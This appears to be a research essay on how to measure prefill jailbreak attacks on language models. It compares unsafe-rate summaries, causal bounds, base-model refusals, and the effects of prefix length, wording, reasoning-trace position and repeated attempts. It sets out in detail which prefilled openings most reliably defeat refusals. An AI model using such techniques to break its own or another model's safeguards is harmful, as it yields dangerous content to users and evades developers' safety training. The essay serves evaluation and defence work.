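The evidence so far is slightly against the idea that a prefix removes the same share of refusals whatever the baseline. Kwon used a weaker prefix, with which the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. A probe of how harmful the model represented each request as being partly predicted which ones it refused. Given one refused request and one non-refused request, the probe scored the refused one higher 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, where chance would be 50%. So a prefix seems to overturn refusals more easily on milder requests. Models probably also refuse milder requests less often without a prefix, so the share of refusals lost would be somewhat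 higher on borderline lists, where the baseline is lower. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from 70 requests and one small model. A direct test would run one model with one prefix on several lists with different baselines and compare how much each summary changes.

Colnet and colleagues prefer subtraction as a general-purpose measure, mainly because the difference separates a treatment's effect from the baseline under a wider range of conditions than the alternatives do. They also value collapsibility, which means that the overall effect is a weighted average of the effects in subgroups. The difference has this property in its simplest form. Collapsibility matters for benchmarks with several categories of harm. Suppose a prefix raises the unsafe rate from 10% to 50% in one category and from 50% to 90% in another of the same size. The difference is 40 points in each category and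 40 points overall. The odds ratio is 9 in each category but 5.4 overall, so a reader who saw only the overall figure would think the prefix had a weaker effect than it did in either category.

Colnet and colleagues' case for the difference is weaker when the outcome is yes or no, as it is here, and they acknowledge that their result then holds only for some baselines. Adding Qwen2.5-7B's 74 points to SmolLM2's baseline of 37% would predict an unsafe rate of 111%, and multiplying that baseline by Qwen2.5-7B's ratio of 38 would predict 1,406%. For harmful effects on yes-or-no outcomes, they describe a model based on Russian roulette. The gun kills the same share of the players who would otherwise have lived, however ill they were beforehand, so the survival ratio stays constant while the difference changes with the baseline. The survival ratio corresponds to retained refusal in prefilling.

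Their medical data show the opposite pattern. A blood-pressure treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients with a baseline risk of about 20% and in those with a baseline risk of 1.5%. The risk fell by 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 points in the second. Because the treatment was beneficial, the plain ratio is the measure to use under Sheps's rule, and it was also the stable one.

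The odds ratio does have one advantage, which is symmetry. If the tester counts refusals instead of non-refusals, the odds ratio becomes its inverse, so Qwen2.5-7B's goes from 155 to 1/155. The ratio of the two rates goes from 38 to 0.24, and a reader can't work out one from the other without the raw rates. Sheps's argument makes this symmetry less valuable, because it gives a reason to prefer one way of counting.

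### Non-refusal and harm

Dividing the two rates, subtracting them or turning them into odds can't correct for counting the wrong thing. Kwon detects refusals by matching phrases, so the 0.76 for Qwen2.5-7B is the share of outputs that weren't refusals. An automated check found step-by-step harmful content in only 16% of that model's prefilled outputs. The true rate of harmful answers is probably between 16% and 76%, since the check misses harmful text that isn't a procedure. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the check flagged 36 of 48 non-refusals, and reading the rest by hand raised the count to 45.

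The choice matters more than most of the differences between formulas. If 16% is the right Uₖ for Qwen2.5-7B, the model stayed safe on at least 84% of requests under the prefix, whereas the table suggests about a quarter. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether success means a policy violation, a non-refusal, useful help towards a harmful goal or a completed task. It adds that one definition may not fit every kind of harm. For example, help with a dangerous activity may need to be correct and usable before it counts, while a harassing message is harmful in itself.

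When the judge does look for useful harmful content, a model's lack of ability can also keep the highest possible unsafe rate below 1. Dividing Uₖ by the uncensored rate Uᵣ adjusts for this. If a prefilled model gives useful harmful answers to 30% of requests and its uncensored version does so for 32%, the prefix has removed nearly all the protection that refusal offered, although 30% sounds moderate. The ratio ignores U₀, so it can't distinguish a strong prefix from a model that seldom refused in the first place. To make both adjustments, a tester could replace the 1 in Abbott's formula with Uᵣ, giving (Uₖ − U₀) / (Uᵣ − U₀). The result is only as reliable as the uncensored reference, and it becomes unstable if Uᵣ is close to U₀.

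### Matching the summary to the question

| Question | Summary |
|---|---|
| What share of its refusals does a model keep under a compliance prefix? | Retained refusal |
| What share of unsafe answers is left after a refusal prefix? | Ratio (NUR) |
| How many more unsafe answers does a prefix cause per 100 requests? | Difference |
| How do several factors jointly affect refusal in a logistic regression? | Odds ratio |
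| How close does a prefilled model come to having no refusals at all? | Share of the uncensored rate |

Testers should report both raw rates alongside whichever summary they pick, because very different models can have the same score. Retained refusal is 0.5 whether a model's refusals fall from 98% to 49% or from 10% to 5%. The ratio of unsafe rates is 2 whether the rate rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. With both rates, readers can calculate any summary that doesn't need an uncensored reference.

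The choice of scale also affects people's decisions. Colnet and colleagues cite two studies from 1992 in which doctors' willingness to treat depended on whether they saw an effect in absolute or relative terms. The choice may well influence people deciding whether to release a model too.

Struppek and colleagues print the rates with and without prefills side by side, which helps in interpreting the results for an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. Without any prefill, the model gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests when they asked each one 115 times. Even a prefill attack that worked on every request could raise that rate by only 17 points, or 1.2-fold. Reported without the two rates, either the difference or the ratio could make the model look robust.

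## What does the ratio say about a model's ability to refuse?

Leong and colleagues treat a high normalised unsafe rate (NUR) as a sign that a model is poor at completing refusals. This inference needs further assumptions, because the ratio compares two totals and doesn't show which requests got a different result when the tester added the prefix. A low ratio is also weak evidence of safety training, since models without any can have very low ratios.

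### Four groups of requests

Suppose a tester sends each request twice, once without a prefix and once with one, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so each run has one fixed result. Every request then belongs to one of four groups:

- **a:** unsafe both times
- **b:** made safe by the prefix
- **c:** made unsafe by the prefix
- **d:** safe both times

Epidemiologists sort people in the same way, by whether they would fall ill with and without some exposure. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* traces the scheme to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins. *Sufficient component cause simulations* calls the four types, in the order listed above, "doomed", "preventive", "causal" and "immune".

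The unsafe answers without a prefix come from groups a and b, and those with a prefix come from groups a and c. So

NUR = (a + c) / (a + b)

The three models in this invented example each received 100 requests. All three have a U₀ of 60%, a Uₖ of 30% and an NUR of 0.5.

| | Unsafe both times (a) | Made safe (b) | Made unsafe (c) | Safe both times (d) | Share of unsafe answers prevented, b / (a + b) |
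|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 50% |
| Model B | 15 | 45 | 15 | 25 | 75% |
| Model C | 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100% |

For model A, the refusal prefix prevents 30 of the 60 unsafe answers and makes none of the safe ones unsafe. For model C, it prevents all 60 unsafe answers but makes 30 of the 40 safe ones unsafe. A developer would want to make model A follow through on its refusals more often, but for model C would want to fix whatever causes a refusal to trigger unsafe answers.

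The formula leaves out group d, the requests that a model handles safely every time, though these are probably the best evidence that it can refuse. For a well-trained chat model, nearly every request is in this group, so the model's NUR depends on the few that are not.

### When the prefix can only help

It is tempting to read 1 − NUR as the share of unsafe answers that the prefix prevents. In terms of the four groups,

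1 − NUR = (b − c) / (a + b)

The share prevented is b / (a + b), so 1 − NUR equals it only if c is zero, meaning that the prefix never makes a safe answer unsafe. Sheps's argument relies on this assumption, called monotonicity. If it fails, 1 − NUR is lower than the share prevented by c / (a + b), which is 25 percentage points for model B and 50 for model C.

The two rates do limit how large this error can be. Group c can't contain more requests than were safe without the prefix, or more than were unsafe with it. The share prevented therefore lies between

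1 − NUR (or 0, if NUR is above 1) and (1 − Uₖ) / U₀ (or 1, if that is smaller)

Tian and Pearl proved in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) that bounds of this kind can't be narrowed without more assumptions or data. Their width depends on the plain unsafe rate, U₀. With an NUR of 0.5, the prefix prevents between 50% and 61% of unsafe answers if U₀ is 90%, but between 50% and 100% if U₀ is 60%. Without U₀, readers can't tell how tight the bounds are for Leong and colleagues' damaged models.

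An NUR above 1 proves that the assumption has failed, unless the difference is due to chance. The model that Kazdan and colleagues trained to refuse first and answer afterwards gave unsafe answers to 56% of requests without a refusal prefix and 65% with one. Per 100 requests, the prefix must have made at least 9 of the 44 safe answers unsafe, and possibly all 44. It may also have made up to 35 unsafe answers safe. The ratio of 1.16 does not show how many answers changed in each direction.

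Milder failures could be common in base models. A base model sometimes repeats the request, which a judge would usually label safe. A refusal opening might push the model into writing like an assistant, and some of those answers could turn harmful. This is a guess, but a tester who kept the paired results can check it by counting the cases in group c.

Sorting requests into groups is harder when the model picks its tokens at random, because a request can change group by chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to keep the randomness fixed. Software can sample a token by adding a random number to each candidate's log-probability and picking the candidate with the highest total. If it reuses the same random numbers after a researcher alters the model, any change in the text comes from the alteration. The method was designed for edits to a model's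 internals, but a tester could adapt it to prefixes. The groups would still depend partly on how the runs are paired, since other ways of pairing them could produce the same two unsafe rates with different groups.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl precisely define two questions that people often confuse when they ask whether one thing caused another. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. The *probability of sufficiency* is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.

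For a refusal prefix, take the absence of the prefix as the cause and an unsafe answer as the outcome. The probability of necessity is then the chance that an unsafe answer would have been safe if the tester had supplied the prefix, which is b / (a + b). Tian and Pearl show that, under monotonicity,

probability of necessity = 1 − 1 / RR

RR is the relative risk, the rate of the outcome with the cause divided by the rate without it. Here RR is U₀ / Uₖ, or 1 / NUR, so the probability of necessity is 1 − NUR. The formula also requires that nothing else differs systematically between the two conditions, which a matched baseline should ensure.

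(The label depends on what one calls the cause. If the prefix is the cause and a safe answer is the outcome, the same fraction b / (a + b) becomes the probability that the prefix is sufficient for safety.)

Courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as a test of legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl point out that this test is cautious, because a relative risk above 2 means the probability of necessity must be above 0.5 even if monotonicity fails. The matching threshold for a refusal prefix is an NUR of 0.5. If the NUR is lower, the prefix must have prevented more than half of the unsafe answers, whatever the grouping. Leong and colleagues' damaged models are close to this threshold, with an NUR of around 50%.

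Here the cause is the compliance prefix. To measure how easily it breaks a model's refusals, a tester needs the probability of sufficiency, the chance that a request the model handles safely without the prefix would get an unsafe answer with it. This is c / (c + d). Under monotonicity it equals (Uₖ − U₀) / (1 − U₀), the share of safe responses lost. Tian and Pearl note that Sheps's measure is the same quantity, and so is the "causal power" that the psychologist Cheng proposed in 1997 in a theory of how people judge causal strength.

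The plain ratio Uₖ / U₀ measures how much of the harm to attribute to the compliance prefix, rather than how well the model can refuse. One minus the inverse of this ratio is the probability of necessity, which here is the share of unsafe answers under the prefix that would not have occurred without it. Among Kwon's models, this share is 63% for SmolLM2 and 97% for Qwen2.5-7B. SmolLM2's share is lower because the model would often have complied without the prefix.

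Epidemiologists have had similar trouble with fractions of this kind, such as the excess rate among exposed people divided by their total rate. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat this fraction as the probability that the exposure caused a given case. Tian and Pearl complain that the literature rarely states the assumptions that would justify this reading. A tester who reports 1 − NUR as "the share of unsafe answers prevented" should state the assumption that the prefix never turns an otherwise safe answer into an unsafe one, or count the cases where it did.

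### How models without refusal training score

Even if the prefix never backfires, NUR measures what the model does after someone else has started the refusal. The model's safety training may contribute little to the result. Qi and colleagues tested five short refusal prefixes on two base models, and the ratios here are calculated from the unsafe rates they found.

| Refusal prefix | Llama-2-7B base, unsafe rate | NUR | Gemma-7B base, unsafe rate | NUR |
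|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | | 85.4% | |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 0.24 | 8.7% | 0.10 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 0.08 | 2.7% | 0.03 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 0.21 | 14.1% | 0.17 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 0.03 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 0.12 | 3.9% | 0.05 |

These models do better on NUR than the damaged chat models, with every ratio in the table less than half of the damaged models' 0.5. If NUR measured a skill that comes from safety training, these models should do badly.

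The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests, prefixes and judges. Qi and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the top score of 5, so a reluctant, partly harmful answer would not count. Answers that open with a refusal may be especially likely to be of this kind, which would make the ratio too low.

However, only a large distortion would remove the gap. For base Llama-2 to reach an NUR of 0.5 with its least effective prefix, its unsafe rate would have to be 34% instead of 16.4%. That would mean the judge missed more than half of the unsafe answers with the prefix and none of those without it.

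### Ordinary continuation, or an early form of refusal?

Base models might do well because they tend to continue whatever text they are given. They might also have learned something about refusing during pretraining, which the prefix then brings out.

Kwon's experiment on base models supports the first explanation, although it used the compliance prefix "Sure, here is". Harmful content fell when Kwon blocked a model's direct attention to the prefix early in the answer, but hardly changed when Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt.

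| Base model | Harmful content, no blocking | Attention to prefix blocked | Same amount blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Blocking attention to the prefix later in the answer had no effect in either model. The experiment is about how the prefix continues to influence the answer after the first generated token, since the blocking can't affect that token.

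Safety training did add some ability to refuse. When Kwon blocked the prefix in the chat version of the smaller model, some of the probability of complying moved to refusal words. The score for this shift was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model.

Kwon still attributes the effect of a prefix like "Sure, here is" mainly to ordinary text continuation. It is reasonable to infer that the same explanation applies to refusal prefixes like "I cannot", but Kwon didn't block attention to a refusal prefix, and refusal could have its own mechanisms.

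This could be true even of base models, because many of them refuse some harmful requests with no prefix. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted answers that opened with a stock refusal phrase. On average the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing indiscriminately.

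*SafeEvo* adds causal evidence. In three base models, it identified a set of components, less than 1% of the total, that seemed to produce refusals. Switching them off almost eliminated refusals and raised the attack success rate on a list of harmful requests from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of random components had a much smaller effect.

The models may have learned these refusals from text written by other chatbots. Two of the models that Kissane and colleagues tested were trained after ChatGPT's release, so their training data may have included ChatGPT's refusals. The third, LLaMA 1, is older but still refused about half of the requests, though more bluntly and sometimes by claiming not to understand.

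The low ratios that Qi and colleagues found for base Llama-2 can't come from copying ChatGPT. According to Kissane and colleagues, the model's training data ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Gemma's data runs into 2023, and its ratio is lower than Llama-2's for all five prefixes. Chatbot text in that data may have lowered the ratio, but the two models differ in many other ways.

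Developers may also have put some refusal training into models released as "base". Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, suspect this of the Qwen family, whose pretrained models already refuse some requests. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues raised the same doubt, pointing out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its training data and that Qwen2's developers had included examples of instruction-following.

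Kwon's experiment used Qwen2.5 models as its examples of models with no safety mechanism, but *SafeEvo* found that the 7-billion-parameter model refuses 35% of harmful requests. Kwon's main conclusion probably still holds, because the smaller base model hardly shifted towards refusal words when Kwon blocked the prefix. It produced less harmful content because it lost track of the answer. Repeating the experiment on an older base model with public training data would make the conclusion more convincing.

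The two explanations may also overlap, because a base model's refusal may itself be a kind of text continuation. One commenter suggested that a base model refuses because it predicts what a character called "assistant" would say, and that it would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman".

A base model's U₀, and therefore its NUR, depends heavily on the wording around the request. In a follow-up check reported in the comments, the base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer format. It refused all of them after an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were claims of incompetence.

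To help separate the explanations, a researcher could switch off the refusal components that *SafeEvo* identified and then give the model a refusal prefix. If the model's NUR stayed low, ordinary continuation would be enough to complete a refusal. If the NUR rose sharply, base models would be relying on something more specific.

### What a high ratio can still detect

NUR can still be useful even if all of this is true. If base models complete most refusals that someone else has started, a chat model that doesn't has probably lost something basic. A high NUR is then a warning that an opening refusal no longer predicts a safe answer, as in Kazdan and colleagues' refuse-then-answer model.

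Tian and colleagues observed this change in a code-writing model. The opening normally mattered a great deal. When they altered the model's internal state to make refusal openings less likely, the attack success rate on 30 harmful requests rose from about 10% to 63%. After they fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, even a very likely refusal opening offered little protection.

Testing only whether a model recognises harm would miss this kind of damage. Tian and colleagues trained probes on three models after harmful fine-tuning, and the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet the models complied with about 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. The plain unsafe rate shows that such a model is unsafe, and a refusal prefix then helps show whether the damage extends past the opening of its answer.

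A tester needs a comparison to judge whether an NUR is high. The base version of the same model is a good choice, provided that both versions get the same requests, prefixes, framing and judge. Its U₀ is usually high enough to give a stable ratio, whereas the undamaged chat model gives so few unsafe answers without a prefix that its ratio is unstable or undefined.

A damaged model with a much higher NUR than its base version has become worse at continuing a refusal. If the two ratios are similar, the tester has learned little about whether the model will refuse without a refusal prefix. Base Gemma, for example, has an NUR of 0.01 with the most effective prefix, but without one it gives harmful answers to 85% of requests.

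## How do the wording, length and position of the prefix change the result?

Base Gemma has a normalised unsafe rate of 0.01 with one short refusal prefix and 0.17 with another. Compliance prefixes can vary far more, from three words of agreement to several hundred words of a harmful answer. Each value of Uₖ therefore describes the result for only one choice of prefix. Two testers who use different prefixes can disagree about how well a model refuses, and sometimes about which of two models refuses better.

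### The effect of length

Qi and colleagues plotted an early version of this curve in 2024. A jailbroken version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had written harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests, and they used the first k tokens of each answer as the prefix. As k grew, the attack success rate against safety-trained models rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals on AdvBench from almost 100% to below 10% in open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which they consider more deeply trained, refused fewer than a quarter of the requests after 100 prefilled tokens.

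Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, compared a short prefix with one of 500 tokens. Their paper proposes a defence, but they also measured models without it. The table gives the unsafe rates of these undefended models on StrongREJECT, a list of 313 harmful requests, and the retained refusal calculated from those rates.

| Model | No prefix | Short prefix | 500 tokens | Retained refusal, short | Retained refusal, 500 |
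|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0% | 82.7% | 92.3% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 77.3% | 91.7% | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Llama-3.1 keeps about twice as large a share of its refusals as Gemma 4 after the short prefix, but the two are nearly level after 500 tokens. On HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, Llama-3.1 has a lower unsafe rate than Qwen3.5 after the short prefix (54.1% against 64.2%) but a higher one after 500 tokens (88.1% against 84.9%). The second gap is about five of 159 requests, so it could easily be chance, but Llama-3.1 no longer has the clear advantage it had with the short prefix.

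The judge in this experiment read only the text that the model added. This is essential with long prefixes, because a judge that also read 500 tokens of harmful text would probably label every answer unsafe, even those where the model went on to refuse.

Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the rising curve. They tracked two signals inside the models, one associated with words of refusal and the other with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both weakened over the course of the prefix. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harm signal had not.

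Changing a prefix's length usually changes its content too. A sentence that opens with "Sure, here is" typically names the request a few words later, so a five-token prefix may be generic agreement while a 15-token prefix agrees to something specific. A 500-token prefix contains part of the harmful answer itself. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would need prefixes of different lengths that commit the model equally. Struppek and colleagues list a systematic study of prefix length as future work.

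Tests with very long prefixes also measure something different from tests with short ones. Zhang and colleagues needed long harmful answers, which strong models rarely write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to be misaligned. Its answers averaged over 3,500 tokens. Anyone who already has the first 500 tokens of such an answer has much of what a refusal was supposed to withhold, so the unsafe rate at that length is a poor measure of how much danger the model adds. It is better at showing whether the model can still refuse once a harmful answer is well under way, however that answer began.

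Training that works at one length can look much weaker at another. The Llama-2 model that Qi and colleagues trained to break off harmful answers had an attack success rate of only 2.8% at five tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma-2-9B model trained in the same way, using 500-token prefixes. It refused between 47% and 61% of requests on four lists, where the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. The training clearly helped, but a reader who had seen only the five-token score would have expected far more of it. (The two results come from different models, so they are not points on a single curve.)

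### The effect of wording

Struppek and colleagues sorted their prefixes into 23 families and compared them on six recent models. With five attempts allowed per request, prefixes that expressed generic agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, those that agreed and named the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the best family succeeded on 73.7%.

A tester who used only the generic phrase might conclude that the problem was largely solved in recent models. A similar phrase worked far better on the small models Kwon tested, though part of that difference comes from Kwon's looser definition of success. Scoring can't explain the differences between prefix families, because they were all tested on the same models and scored by the same judges.

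No single wording works well on every model. Some families of prefixes work well on several models and others only on particular ones. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a model that reasons before answering, the most effective family succeeded on 32.4% of requests. The rate was 75% when counting every request on which at least one family succeeded. A prefix written specifically for this model reached 54.8%. A report could give any of these figures as "the" prefill attack success rate, and the model would look reasonably robust or quite fragile depending on the choice.

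### Prefixes in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before its final answer, and a tester can place a prefix in either part. In one such model, changing the placement raised the attack success rate from 25% to at least 99%. The change also affected whether the model reasoned before answering, so position may not be the whole cause.

Testers must also decide how to score a model that writes something harmful in its reasoning and then refuses in its final answer. When Struppek and colleagues placed prefixes at the start of the reasoning, successful attacks on the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking produced harmful content almost entirely in the reasoning, and a refusal often followed. In the samples the researchers read, the harmful text was usually well organised, with step-by-step instructions or working code. They counted these cases as successful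 attacks.

Counting harmful reasoning as a failure, even when the model ends by refusing, is the right choice for measuring the danger of an open-weight model, because the person running it can read everything it writes. It is less suitable for a hosted service that hides the reasoning and shows users only the refusal. It also obscures part of the model's ability to refuse, since a model that stops at the end has still recovered.

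Suppose a model writes harmful reasoning for 80 of 100 requests but refuses 60 of those 80 in its final answer, and handles the other 20 safely throughout. Its unsafe rate is 80% if the judge counts the reasoning and 20% if the judge reads only final answers. Reporting both rates lets readers use the one that fits their situation. The tester also needs to identify answers that hit the length limit, which was 4,096 tokens in Struppek and colleagues' tests of harmful requests, because a model cut off during its reasoning had no chance to refuse at the end.

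Switching the reasoning off avoids the question but changes the system being tested. Yang and colleagues did this for both Qwen models they studied, so their rates may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

### Turning a curve into a number

A table or leaderboard often has room for only one figure per model. The usual ways of calculating that figure can rank the same models differently, as these two invented models show.

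| Prefix length (tokens) | Model A, unsafe rate | Model B, unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 15 | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 70% | 40% |
| Mean | 40% | 40% |
| Worst | 70% | 40% |

Model A is safer at five tokens, the models tie on the mean, and model B is safer at the worst length.

**A fixed length** is the simplest choice. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used six tokens for its main results. *SafeThinker* (2026) applies Qi and colleagues' procedure at 10, 20 and 40 tokens. A fixed length makes models easy to compare within a study, but it doesn't show how they behave at other lengths, and a developer could train a model to do well at exactly that length.

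**The worst prefix** is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. It has two versions, and Struppek and colleagues report both. One finds the family with the highest success rate and uses it for every request. The other counts a request as a success if any family worked on it. These are the 32.4% and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The second can never be lower than the first, and both can only rise or stay the same as the tester adds families, so the size of the collection has to accompany the result. (The matched baseline then needs just as many attempts.)

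**The mean over prefixes** also depends on which prefixes are in the collection. Averaging Struppek and colleagues' generic and best families gives about 47%. Adding a third family that never worked would lower the mean to 31%, though the models would be no safer. The mean is meaningful only if the prefixes represent something in particular, such as the attacks a service receives.

Means can also hide large differences between models. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained models to spread refusal over several internal mechanisms, so that one could fail without the others. They tested five models with prefixes of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens. Averaged over models and lengths, the attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7% after training. Three of the trained models stayed at or below 5.5% at every length, while Llama-3-8B stayed between 83.5%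 and 87.5% and accounted for most of the remaining successful attacks. The fifth model, Llama-2-7B, must therefore have averaged roughly 5% to 25%.

The difference between average and worst-case harm also matters when prefilling is one of several attacks. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against prefilling and four attacks that edit the model's parameters. Latent adversarial training, an older defence, had an average harm score of 0.003 under prefilling, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.506 under the attack that worked best against it. The paper also combines safety and answer quality into an overall score. Replacing average harm with worst-case harm lowered this score by 58% for latent adversarial training and by 7% for the paper's own method.

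**The area under the curve** is a mean over lengths that allows for uneven spacing. For lengths from a to b, it is

average unsafe rate = (area under Uₖ between a and b) / (b − a)

With evenly spaced lengths, as in Coalson and Hong's test, an ordinary mean gives almost the same result. With uneven spacing, the choice of scale matters more. If a tester measures at 5, 25, 100 and 500 tokens, the stretch from 100 to 500 makes up 81% of the range, so very long prefixes dominate the area. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of length counts equally, the same stretch makes up 35%. A logarithmic scale seems more sensible when most of the change happens within the first few dozen tokens, but either choice is a judgement about which lengths matter.

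**Recovery within a set number of tokens** measures how soon the model refuses after the prefix ends. For a prefix of k tokens,

R(k, m) = share of answers in which a refusal begins within the next m tokens

Zhang and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases within m = 50 tokens. Their results are therefore recovery rates, and subtracting a recovery rate from one doesn't give the rate of unsafe answers. A model counts as a failure if it refuses at token 60, or if it produces harmless text without refusing. It counts as a success if it adds a dangerous detail and then refuses at token 45, or if it refuses and then returns to the harmful answer.

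The measure is still useful because it shows how late a model refuses, which an unsafe rate does not. Two models might both refuse half the time, one within ten tokens and the other after several paragraphs. Reporting R for a few values of m would show this difference, and a judge could check how much harmful text appeared before the refusal.

### Keeping test prefixes out of training

Developers can train models on prefixes, so a low unsafe rate might mean only that the model has learned to refuse after familiar openings. A tester can check this with prefixes that were not used in training.

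Brugere and colleagues trained models to refuse after 86 different agreeable openings, then tested them with two other forms of prefix and with requests from a list they had not used in training. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score under prefilling was 0.101 for the original model, 0.022 with the full defence, and 0.062 with the defence minus its prefix training. So about half of the improvement came from the prefix training, which must have carried over to openings outside the training set. Adding the same training to another defence, ReFAT, cut its score from 0.532 to 0.199.

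This is good evidence of transfer between short openings. Transfer to a much longer prefix, or to a very different family, is a harder test. The earlier Gemma-2-9B result at 500 tokens suggests that models may only partly pass it.

Using different prefixes for training and testing may not be enough if they come from the same families. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes training on 23 prefixes for each request in ClearHarm, following Struppek and colleagues' classification. A model trained this way would have an advantage on Struppek and colleagues' benchmark, since it would have been trained on the same requests and the same kinds of prefix. Testing on new variants would reduce the overlap, but keeping entire families out of training would better test whether what the model learned generalizes.

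The choice of requests also needs care, because it can change the result. Xue and colleagues tested a defence that requires no training. The model first reads a few example conversations in which the answer starts agreeably, then turns to a refusal with a word such as "however". For Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the share of AdvBench answers without a refusal phrase from 73.1% to 4.4%. On SorryBench, another set of requests, the share fell only from 57.3% to 53.1%. They conclude that how well such defences work often depends on how closely the examples resemble the request, and they expect the same of fine-tuning.

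### Prefixes from the model itself and from elsewhere

Most harmful prefixes in these studies come from another model. Qi and colleagues took theirs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zhang and colleagues from their misaligned GPT model, and Struppek and colleagues mostly from an uncensored version of Google's Gemma 3. This is partly necessary because a well-trained model seldom writes a harmful opening. It also lets researchers give every model exactly the same text.

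The drawback is that the text may be unlike anything the model would write. A tester can measure this with the average log-probability that the model gives to the prefix:

(1/k) × [log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

A lower value means the text is less likely under the model. The first token of a harmful answer will usually be unlikely in a safety-trained model, so the values for later tokens are better evidence about style. If those values are also low, the model would probably have worded the answer differently even if it had complied.

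It is hard to predict which way an unfamiliar prefix biases the result. It could make a refusal more likely if the change of style disrupts the answer or the model detects the inserted text, or less likely if it puts the model in a situation that its safety training never covered. Struppek and colleagues' results with prefixes tailored to particular models hint that a closer match can help an attack, but those prefixes differed in content as well as style.

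Training experiments give clearer evidence that the source of a text matters. Coalson and Hong compared two versions of their method on Gemma-2-2B. One trained on answers the model had written itself, and the other on ready-made answers, some from Llama-3-8B. The version trained on the model's own answers had a 46.8% lower attack success rate, averaged over four attacks that work through the user's message. Coalson and Hong suspect that the other version learned irrelevant features of style. The experiment is only indirectly relevant here because it compared training answers rather than test prefixes.

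A tester could get prefixes in the model's own words by sampling many answers, keeping those that begin to comply and cutting them off after k tokens. But if a model complies with 2% of requests, 100 requests with one answer each will yield only about two usable prefixes, probably for the requests it was least likely to refuse. More sampling helps, but some requests may never produce a harmful opening. An uncensored version of the same model could supply prefixes for nearly all the requests in a similar style, though removing the refusals may also have changed how it writes.

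A shared set of foreign prefixes is probably the better default for comparing models, because differences in the results then can't come from differences in the text. Prefixes from the model itself are better for estimating what happens when random sampling leads it into a harmful answer. If a tester runs both kinds on the same requests at the same lengths, the gap between the two curves shows how much the origin of the prefix matters for that model.

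## How many attempts and how many requests does a fair comparison need?

A tester who tries five variants of each of 23 prefix families on a request gives the model 115 chances to produce an unsafe answer. If the run without a prefix allows only one chance, the comparison mixes the effect of the prefix with the effect of repeated attempts. The comparison also needs enough requests, because a ratio based on a handful of unsafe answers can easily be several times too high or too low.

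### One attempt or many

A *one-shot rate* is the share of requests that get an unsafe answer on a single attempt. A *best-of-K rate* is the share that get at least one unsafe answer in K attempts. If every attempt has the same probability p of an unsafe answer, independently of the others, then all K answers are safe with probability (1 − p)^K. So

P(at least one unsafe answer in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

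Suppose p is 0.01 without a prefix and 0.10 with one.

| Attempts, K | Without prefix | With prefix | Ratio | Retained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 41% | 8.4 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.5% | 2.5 | 0.009 |
| 115 | 68.5% | almost 100% | 1.5 | below 0.0001 |

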